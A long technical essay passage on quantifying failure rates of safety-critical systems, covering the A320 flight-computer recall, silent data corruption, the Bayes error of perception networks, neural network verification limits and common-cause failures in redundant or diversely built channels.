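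The pitch-down, the injuries and the recall are well documented, but the role of radiation is an inference. Airbus ran tests on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and, according to SIDC, ruled out every explanation except a single-event upset. Airbus (2025) publicly blamed "intense solar radiation". Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, the radiation specialists who wrote the Surrey comment, found this puzzling because radiation at that altitude was normal that day. SIDC considers an ordinary cosmic ray the most plausible cause. If that is right, the same thing could have happened on any flight, even without a solar storm.

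Official investigators have been more cautious. In its preliminary report of January 2026, the NTSB said Airbus had identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels wrote in May that the investigation was still open. In July the European regulator, EASA, replaced its emergency order with *Flight Controls* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104. It too calls a malfunction of the computer only a possible contributing factor, and it does not mention radiation.

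Outside experts can only guess why the new software was more sensitive. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin suggested that computers with L104 might contain more sensitive hardware, or that the new program might act on some stored condition that the old one did not use. Airbus's instructions support the second explanation, since on many aircraft mechanics loaded the old software into the same computers. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the program did not keep spare copies of the data it needed. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight.

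If the radiation explanation is right, L104 raised q, the probability that a strike would move the elevators, without changing how often particles struck the computer. Suppose an update adds one unprotected 32-bit number, and a change to any of its bits would cause a dangerous movement. At 0.75 FIT per bit, the update adds 24 FIT, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A test aircraft would have to fly for about 42 million hours, on average, before such a failure occurred, but a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have one about every two years. Test flights would almost certainly miss such a weakness. Engineers could find it much sooner by fault injection, deliberately changing bits in a running computer and watching what happens.

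A failure of this kind also falls between the two categories that the standards use, because it needs both a random physical event and a weakness in the software. So a manufacturer who keeps the old hardware failure rate after a software update, because the hardware is the same, could be badly wrong.

### Silent data corruption

Besides particles, manufacturing defects can cause wrong results, and some are too slight for the manufacturer's tests to detect. A chip with such a defect may work correctly for weeks, then get a multiplication wrong without raising any error signal.

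Data centre owners look for these chips by running calculations with known answers on many machines. Meta (2025) reported silent data corruption in about one device per thousand. Engineers had reduced bit flips from radiation to about one per million devices. Both figures are proportions of devices, so converting them to FIT requires knowing how often an affected device produces an error.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking in tests of processors already known to be defective. For defective AI accelerators, chips built to train and run neural networks, the median was 916,000, measured by adding checks to thousands of real training jobs. At that rate, a defective accelerator produces a wrong output about every 1,100 hours, or six and a half weeks of continuous running. The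 errors recur in the same chips, so restarting the computer does not stop them.

If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and each defective one errs at that rate, the average over all accelerators is about 916 FIT. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate sources and treats a median as a mean. For comparison, Glenn Lockwood's online notes on *silent data corruption* list six such events in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about 280 FIT. That is about a third of the first estimate, and it includes only the corruptions that somebody noticed.

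| | Rate per hour | FIT |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation target for one catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| ISO 26262 target, level D | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| Silent corruptions noticed, per H100 GPU | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 280 |
| Interruptions from GPU, link or memory failures, per H100 GPU | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,300 |
| Wrong outputs from a defective AI accelerator | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 916,000 |
| Upsets in a gigabyte of memory at cruising altitude | 6 | 6 × 10⁹ |

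The first two rows give limits on dangerous failures. The other rows include errors and breakdowns of every kind, most of which would harm nobody even in a car or an aircraft.

The errors are also spread unevenly across chips, which the average does not show. On these figures, 999 chips in a thousand almost never produce a silent error, and the other one produces them regularly. This makes road testing weaker evidence, because a test fleet of 100 cars with one chip each has a 90% chance of containing no defective chip, however far it drives. A production fleet of 3,000 would contain about three. The true proportion could be lower for cars, whose chips may be screened more strictly than data-centre chips, but a small test fleet would be equally poor at revealing it.

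### What a wrong number does to a neural network

A neural network does millions of multiplications for each image, and an error in one of them often makes no difference to the result. The effect depends largely on which bit is wrong. Computers commonly store a number such as 0.5 in 32 bits. Changing the last bit alters it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible, but changing the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's size, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. That value can dominate everything the network calculates from it.

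Fault injection shows the same sensitivity in training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes experiments that injected faults while a single GPU trained a language model. The effect depended on the position of the bit, the type of calculation and the stage at which the fault occurred, and some faults seriously disrupted training. Repeating the latest training step after detecting a fault was an effective remedy.

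Repeating a step is harder to rely on in a moving car, mainly because the error has to be detected first. During training, engineers can watch for a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of the model's errors, but a car on the road has no correct answers to compare with its own. The car does receive a new camera image several times a second, so an error in processing one image may disappear with the next. An error in one of the network's stored weights, the numbers set by training, would affect every image until the computer corrected or reloaded that weight.

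Many fault-injection experiments assume a particular form of hardware error, such as a change to one random bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) tested this kind of assumption by simulating a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, using three million hours of simulator time. Some of the resulting errors changed several bits at once, and some were clustered among calculations that the GPU carries out together. These errors may cause failures even in a network that tolerates single random changes.

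### Solar storms and other external events

Records of ordinary operation provide little evidence about rare events that affect every machine at once. Ryden and Dyer describe a radiation storm in 1956 that was 100 times more intense than the one in November 2025, and they think avionics standards do not yet deal adequately with such storms. SIDC also mentions Miyake events, which are far stronger and occur once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

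One Miyake event every 10,000 years is a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and one every 1,000 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. If each event brought down every aircraft then in the air, these events alone would put the long-run average failure rate 10 to 100 times above the 10⁻⁹ target. Nobody has shown that a Miyake event would do this, but manufacturers cannot rule it out by citing decades of safe flying, because no such event occurred in those decades.

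The most frequent external danger to a car is other drivers, and better hardware would not have prevented a collision like the one in Dallas. If the claimed bound excludes deaths that other drivers cause, the lowest possible failure rate must exclude them too.

### Estimating the failure floor

To estimate p_l from accident statistics, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, one would take each physical cause, divide the number of events, k, by the hours of operation, T, and multiply by the probability q that an event is fatal. Adding up the causes gives

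p_l ≈ Σ (k / T) × q

The six silent corruptions in Llama 3's 21.2 million GPU-hours are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 600 FIT. This sixfold uncertainty matters much less than the thousandfold uncertainty in q, which is much harder to estimate. If one corruption in 10,000 killed someone, a car with one such GPU would cause 9 × 10⁻¹³ deaths per mile at 30 mph from this source. If only one in ten million did, the figure would be about 10⁻¹⁵, the value that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration.

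Ordinary mechanical parts probably contribute far more. If 1% of US road deaths began with a failed part, such as a tyre or a brake, those failures would cause 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, which equals the total death rate of a car 100 times safer than human drivers. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile to be right, failed parts would have to cause only about one road death in eleven million.

The failure rate observed in today's cars is probably higher than the lowest possible rate for a new design. Many cars on the road are old and badly maintained, while a robotaxi company can inspect its tyres every day, and a driverless car might handle a burst tyre better than a startled human. An assessor who needs a value that the true rate cannot lie below should therefore choose one below the observed rate, and how far below is a matter of engineering judgement.

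Every known material and component can fail, which is the reason to believe that the lowest possible failure rate is above zero. A record without failures would not show this, because it gives only an upper bound on the rate.

No law of physics fixes the value of this floor, though, and engineers have often lowered it. In theory, redundancy can lower it a great deal. If three independent computers each give a wrong output once in 100,000 hours, the probability that two of them are wrong in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The real gain is smaller because some causes affect all three computers together. Zhao and colleagues define the floor, p_l, relative to "current vehicle technology", so it can change as the technology does.

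How often a car fails depends on its own parts, so later improvements in technology do not help a car that is already on the road. A value of p_l therefore applies to one design, including its software, in one environment. A developer who changes the design or the environment has to estimate p_l again. If Airbus's explanation is correct, a three-hour software change altered the rate of hardware-caused failures in most of the recalled A320s, even though they kept the same computers.

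## Errors that training cannot remove from a learned component

Even if its hardware never failed, a driverless car would sometimes misread its camera images, because an image does not always contain enough information to show what is in front of the car. A grey shape at the edge of the headlight beam might be a pedestrian in a dark coat or a shadow on an empty road. If both produce the same pixels, the network must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. More training cannot remove this error because it cannot add information to the image.

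### The Bayes error

Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a task the Bayes error. For a question with two possible answers, let η(x) be the probability that a pedestrian is present when the camera records image x. The best classifier picks the likelier answer, so it is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of this smaller probability over all the images the car meets:

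Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

The formula dates from the 1960s. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses it to estimate the limit for real data sets.

Suppose that one frame in a million is equally likely to show a pedestrian or an empty road, and that every other frame is clear. The best possible classifier is wrong on half of the ambiguous frames, so its error rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 10 frames a second, a camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the classifier makes 0.018 errors per hour, or about one every 56 hours. That is 18 million times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

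The formula gives false alarms and missed pedestrians equal weight. A cautious classifier could answer "pedestrian" on every ambiguous frame. Its error rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁷, but all its errors would be false alarms. The Bayes error therefore sets a minimum for the total error rate but not for the rate of missed pedestrians. False alarms can also be dangerous, for example when they cause sudden braking on a motorway.

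A classifier can also have a very low error rate and still be useless. If one frame in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, a classifier that always answers "empty road" is right 99.99% of the time and misses every pedestrian. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) recommends the balanced error rate for such cases. Here, that is the average of the error rates on frames with and without pedestrians, which is 50% for this classifier.

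### From a wrong frame to an accident

The figure of 0.018 per hour is the rate of errors, not of accidents. An error hurts someone only if it lasts long enough to change how the car drives while a person is in the car's path, and nothing else corrects it in time.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway simulations in which a car's perception system temporarily lost the vehicle ahead. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds (four frames at 10 frames a second) led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. Deliberate attacks caused the disappearances, so the figures show how harmful such a gap is but not how often one occurs.

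The fog or low sun that makes one frame ambiguous is usually still there in the next, so errors in successive frames are not independent. If they were, the probability of five in a row would be about 3 × 10⁻³², which is negligible. Suppose instead that ambiguous frames come in runs of 50, with each run lasting five seconds. At the example's rate of 0.036 ambiguous frames per hour, a run would begin about every 1,400 hours, and half of the runs would involve a real pedestrian.

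Suppose also that the classifier outputs "empty road" throughout, that the pedestrian is in the car's path one time in 100, and that the car's other protections fail one time in 100. The car would then hit someone 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. This is 500,000 times lower than the hourly error rate, but still about ten times the death rate of a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Not every such collision would be fatal, however.

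Both factors of 100 are guesses, and the second may be too high. A correction module in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) recovered 33 of 45 unsafe scenarios caused by perception errors, so it failed in about one in four.

### Adding information or declining to answer

A pedestrian is either on the road or not, but a single image may not show which. Earlier frames or a second sensor may resolve the ambiguity. Extra information can never raise the Bayes error, because the best classifier could always ignore it.

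If a radar gave the right answer on 99% of the ambiguous frames, the error in the example would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per frame. Accuracy of 99% over all frames might not be enough, because the ambiguous frames may be hard for the radar too. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections and that lens flare can distort video.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that training cannot reduce the Bayes error but better data collection can. A car with only a camera may have a higher minimum failure rate than the same car with radar added, so a developer who calls an error irreducible should say for which sensors.

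A classifier could also decline to answer. If it declined on exactly the ambiguous frames, it would make no errors and would decline only 0.036 times per hour. But a moving car still has to do something, and the sensible response is to slow down as if a pedestrian were there.

The classifier would also have to recognise which frames are ambiguous, and its probabilities may not show this. Ideally they are calibrated, meaning that a pedestrian is present in 70% of the frames to which the classifier gives a 70% probability. Ushio and colleagues note that many neural networks need further adjustment to be calibrated, and show that calibration is not enough to identify ambiguous frames. If half of all frames contained a pedestrian, a classifier that answered "50%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, even if every frame were clear.

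### Limited data, wrong labels and unfamiliar scenes

Much of the error in a real network is reducible. Bensalem and colleagues divide the total into the Bayes error, the approximation error and the estimation error. The approximation error arises because even the best network of a given architecture may fall short of the best possible classifier. The estimation error arises because training on limited data does not find that best network. A test measures only the sum of the three, so a measured error rate gives only an upper limit on the Bayes error.

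Limited data also leave the total error rate uncertain, especially in rare conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a modern object detector on a large collection of driving images. The detector found 65% of the labelled people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The 95% confidence interval for the rate in fog is about 8% to 45%, so the detector is almost certainly worse in such fog, but 22 people are too few to show how much worse. More foggy images would narrow the interval but would not show how many of the missed people were impossible to see.

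Researchers can estimate the Bayes error by asking many people to label each image and treating their disagreement as ambiguity. Ushio and colleagues did this for the task of telling animals from other objects, using 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate that an existing neural network had achieved on the same images, so it cannot be a true lower limit on error. The labellers saw the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and their disagreement partly reflected how hard such images are for humans.

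Even with perfect labels, estimating how often ambiguous frames occur would require a lot of data. If one frame in a million is ambiguous, finding 100 of them takes about 100 million frames, and 100 are only enough to estimate their frequency to within about 20%.

Labelling mistakes limit what a test can measure, even when every image is clear. If one label in 1,000 is wrong at random, a perfect classifier will appear to make 10,000 errors in a test of ten million frames. The best classifier in the earlier example would make about five real errors in the same test, and the results would not distinguish them from the 10,000 apparent ones. People could check every frame on which the network and the label disagree, which is feasible for 10,000 frames, but they would still miss any mistake that the network and the label share. Shared mistakes are a real risk if the network learned from labels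 made in the same way.

Unfamiliar inputs cause another kind of error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network that reads German traffic signs with 96% accuracy. Its accuracy is 88% on Belgian signs of the same types and 82% on Chinese signs. The foreign signs may be no more ambiguous than the German ones, and training on them would probably remove much of the difference. The Bayes error is an average over a particular mixture of images, so its value for one country is a poor guide to its value for another, or for the same roads after conditions change.

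### Language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also make errors that come from gaps in their training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, link these errors to classification. They consider a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test: if it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the statement counts as valid. They prove that

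generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − r − δ

Here r is the ratio of valid to wrong answers, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For birthdays, r is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the classifier can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A calibrated model that names a date will then nearly always name a wrong one. The paper also derives a bound from facts that occur only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays there occur exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after its first stage of training.

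Looking up the birthday would settle the question, so this is not a Bayes error like the one on the ambiguous frame. Kalai and colleagues also argue that such errors are avoidable, since a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes them. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give no credit for that reply, and they propose penalties for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. In safety-critical use, declining to answer helps only if the rest of the system can act safely without an answer.

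### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing checks individual inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input in a stated set. The most common property to prove is local robustness. A program called a verifier takes one image and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from it only slightly at each pixel.

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible images, far too many to test one by one. In the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report, verifiers had 100 seconds to solve each problem of this kind.

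The proof is strong, but it covers only images close to one original, not a different pedestrian on a different street. A robust answer can also be wrong. The two networks in this part of the competition, which their designers had kept small to make verification easier, classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary images correctly.

Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of all the images that contain one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that anyone who could write down what a correct network should do would probably not need a network. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) similarly explains that the field concentrates on local robustness because it remains well defined when a full specification is impractical.

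Network size is another obstacle to verification. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but there were only 18 problems for it, some of which changed only a single pixel. The object detector was a much reduced version of a real one and worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels. These limits may change quickly, since two people built the second-place verifier in two months with an AI coding agent. However, someone would still have to define what counts as a pedestrian before even a faster verifier could check a pedestrian detector.

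Proofs are more useful for networks with few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. One set of problems in the competition uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can state rules for whole ranges of situations and try to prove them.

Even then, the proof usually concerns an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, whereas a real computer rounds. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, and a different order of operations can give a different result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect such differences and change their behaviour on certain computers. These networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary network has no such mechanism,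 and rounding would usually matter only where two answers are almost equally likely. But a safety case that relies on a proof should show that the proof applies to the network as it runs in the car. Verifiers can also contain mistakes, which is why the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one.

These errors make it hard to argue that a learned component is probably fault-free, as an assessor might for a short conventional program. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a "possibly perfect" learned model exists for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. If some inputs are truly ambiguous, even the best possible network will sometimes be wrong. It is more useful for an assessor to ask how likely the component is to meet a stated failure rate above zero.

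### Turning a network's error rate into a system failure rate

If each image counts as one demand and each kind of image is as common in the test as in service, a network's error rate is its probability of failure per demand. A safety target, however, applies to a whole trip or flight, which contains many images.

Some recent work examines how errors depend on conditions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates accident probabilities at intersections for assumed perception failure probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and finds visibly more accidents at 10⁻³. Herd and colleagues instead use measured results to estimate the detection rate for each combination of weather and time of day, then weight each rate by how often those conditions occur. The average detection rate for people stays at 65%, but its uncertainty, by their measure, is about 21 times larger than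 when they pool all the images. The extra uncertainty comes from rare conditions and from not knowing exactly how common each condition is. The result is still a detection rate per person and image, and they do not estimate how many misses would lead to a collision.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works backward from a safety target to the error rate a network may have. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missed warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots should see the sign themselves. The network's share of the target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

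The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability m, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The target is met exactly at m ≈ 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. To check the network's error rate to within 0.012, about half of that margin, takes at least 26,393 independent test images.

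So a network that misses one image in ten appears good enough for a system that may fail only once in 5,000 operations. The improvement comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence, as a comparison with the opposite extreme shows:

| Miss probability per image | System failure if images are independent | System failure if all 12 images fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.2 |
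| 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |

In the last row, the formula gives a failure rate below one in a billion per operation for a network that misses one image in 50. That rate is not credible for 12 images of the same sign taken seconds apart.

A small amount of dependence between misses is enough to push the failure rate above the target. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000 the sun shines into the lens and hides the sign in all 12 images. This alone causes 10⁻³ failures per operation, five times the target. Yet it raises the average miss rate per image only from 0.1 to 0.1009, and a test with a tolerance of 0.012 would almost certainly not detect the difference.

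Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to show that a system meets them. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting point for design. To verify the target directly, engineers would have to count whole approaches instead of images. By the formula for failure-free tests, they would need about 15,000 representative approaches without a missed sign to be 95% confident that the system misses signs on at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches.

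## Redundant channels and monitors, and the faults they share

Where the failure of one part could kill people, engineers usually add another that can do the same job. They call each complete path from sensor to action a channel. If two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Redundancy can therefore make a system far less likely to fail than its parts.

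Like the calculation for 12 images of a taxiway sign, this one assumes that failures are independent. Two pumps in the same room stop together if the room floods, which is called a common-cause failure. If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, that cause alone makes the system fail on 10⁻⁶ of demands, a hundred times the rate given by multiplication.

### The beta factor

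The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction β of a channel's failures disable every channel at once and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability Q per demand, and one working channel is enough, a two-channel system fails with probability

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For channels that each fail on 10⁻⁴ of demands, the model gives:

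| Share of failures that are common (β) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shared term dominates once β exceeds Q, which is only 0.01% here. Adding a third channel then barely reduces the system's failure probability, which cannot fall below β times that of a single channel, however many channels are added.

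Engineers lower β by putting channels in different rooms, giving them separate power supplies, or having them measure different quantities, such as temperature and pressure. For hardware, β is typically 1% to 10%. Copying a channel does not protect against software design faults, because when two copies of a program receive the same input, either both fail or neither does.

### Separately written programs

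One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Its supporters hoped that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After the students had tested their own work, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

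Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007 per input. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, but the actual number was 1,255.

The result annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined UCLA experiment had found hardly any identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not measure how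 often programs fail together. UCLA had not tested this, and in Knight and Leveson's programs, quite different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code often caused failures on the same input.

A later experiment that NASA led is harder to dismiss, because its development method was close to the one the critics recommended and one of the critics took part. It too rejected independence. The failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply also show how much the voting helped:

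| | Knight and Leveson | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 |
| Average failure rate of one program, per input | 0.0007 | 0.006 |
| Average failure rate of a three-program vote, per input | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Improvement from voting | about 17 times | about 30 times |
| Improvement if failures were independent | about 480 times | about 56 times |

Diversity was well worth having, but it reduced failures much less than expected from multiplying the programs' failure rates, and the shortfall was larger for the better programs. A vote fails when any two of its three programs fail together, so these figures imply that an average pair failed together at least 2% as often as a single program failed in the students' experiment, and at least 1% as often in NASA's. The 1% in the opening example is therefore not especially pessimistic.

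The usual explanation, from the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that 99% of demands are so easy that no program fails on them, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program then fails on 10⁻³ of demands overall. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give. In general,

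P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities and θ is the chance that a program from a given team fails on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if both teams find the same demands hard. It could even be negative if one team's hard demands were easy for the other, which is a reason to make teams use different methods instead of merely keeping them apart.

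Airbus has long used diverse software in its flight controls. When Littlewood and Rushby published *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* in 2012, they knew of no critical failure in these systems, despite enormous use. However, we cannot tell from this record how much is due to diversity and how much to careful development.

### Why nobody can test for independence at very low rates

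Better programs might conceivably fail independently even though students' programs do not. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why no experiment could establish independence for the most demanding targets. They consider a system that takes a majority vote among three programs, each of which runs once a second and fails on one input in a million. The system fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour if the programs fail independently, but otherwise its probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

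The only direct way to narrow that range is to measure how often two programs fail together. The system's failure rate includes this rate in full, not multiplied by another small number, so it must be as low as the target for the whole system. Measuring it therefore takes as long as testing the whole system. The beta factor has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1% for two channels that each have a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure per demand, a tester needs 3 million demands without a joint failure. The same test would directly demonstrate a probability below 10⁻⁶ for the pair.

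A shorter test can be misleading. Suppose each program fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour and two of them fail together 10⁻⁷ times per hour. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. Anyone who took the absence of joint failures as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical failures in computers with separate cases, power supplies and shielding, although nobody can test it for hardware any more than for software. Physical laws govern how such parts break, but programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and there is no comparable theory for predicting when two people will make the same one.

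### Separately trained neural networks

Coding agents are built on neural networks, so their mistakes offer some evidence about whether separately trained networks err together. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents from five companies. According to The Shape of Code, the agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the acceptance test.

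| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided between 7 and 71 times as often as they would if they were independent. The nearly identical counts in three languages suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused the failures in each language. The specification, which every program shared, may be part of the cause.

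There is good reason to expect something similar in perception. The object detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed 35% of people overall but 77% of those in fog at dawn or dusk. Suppose a second detector had the same miss rate in each condition, and the two erred independently within each condition. Multiplying the overall rates would suggest that both detectors miss the same person 12% of the time, but in fog at dawn or dusk this would happen about 60% of the time.

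Truly ambiguous images set a minimum error rate that a second network using the same camera cannot lower. In the earlier example of one ambiguous frame in a million, two networks that both answer "empty road" on those frames will both miss a pedestrian on at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ of all frames. If each network missed a pedestrian on 10⁻⁴ of frames and their misses were independent, both would miss one on only 10⁻⁸ of frames.

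Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of perception networks are more reliable than their members. They also note that researchers have found disruptive image patterns that work against any classifier, so separately trained networks share some weaknesses. Attackers have to construct these patterns, which therefore provide little evidence about ordinary driving. A developer could run two pedestrian detectors on the same labelled images and count the pedestrians both miss, but this would measure β only at moderate failure rates and only for conditions the images cover. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and claim 10⁻⁸.

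### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which the probabilities for two channels can be multiplied. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it is fault-free. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so it might be fault-free.

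Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not fault-free. Leaving hardware failures aside, Littlewood and Rushby prove that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it contains a fault. A cautious assumption is that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does. The probability that the system fails on a given demand is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails on that demand and the simple channel contains a fault.

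These two events are independent, given p_A and p_B, because the complex channel's failure depends on which demand arrives, while the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't from the time its designers finish it. A hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the simple channel has a fault.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds all possible demands, with black balls for the demands on which the complex channel fails. The other holds every program that the simple channel's developers might have written, with black balls for the faulty ones. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

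The second urn also suggests a way to estimate p_B. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) propose basing the estimate on earlier programs that the same process produced.

### When the simple channel's hardware can fail

A fault-free design still runs on parts that break. The 2017 paper extends the result to a simple channel that is only nearly perfect, meaning that it fails with at most some small probability, written here as h. The bound becomes

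P(system fails on a demand) ≤ h × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

where p_B is now the probability that the channel is not even nearly perfect. Zhao and colleagues were thinking of design faults too rare to matter in a plant's lifetime. But the proof needs only an upper limit on how often the channel fails, so h can also stand for hardware failures.

Suppose p_A is 10⁻⁴, p_B is 10⁻³ and h is 10⁻⁶. The original product is 10⁻⁷, but the new bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from hardware. If better proofs reduce p_B to 10⁻⁵, the product falls to 10⁻⁹, but the bound stays at about 10⁻⁶.

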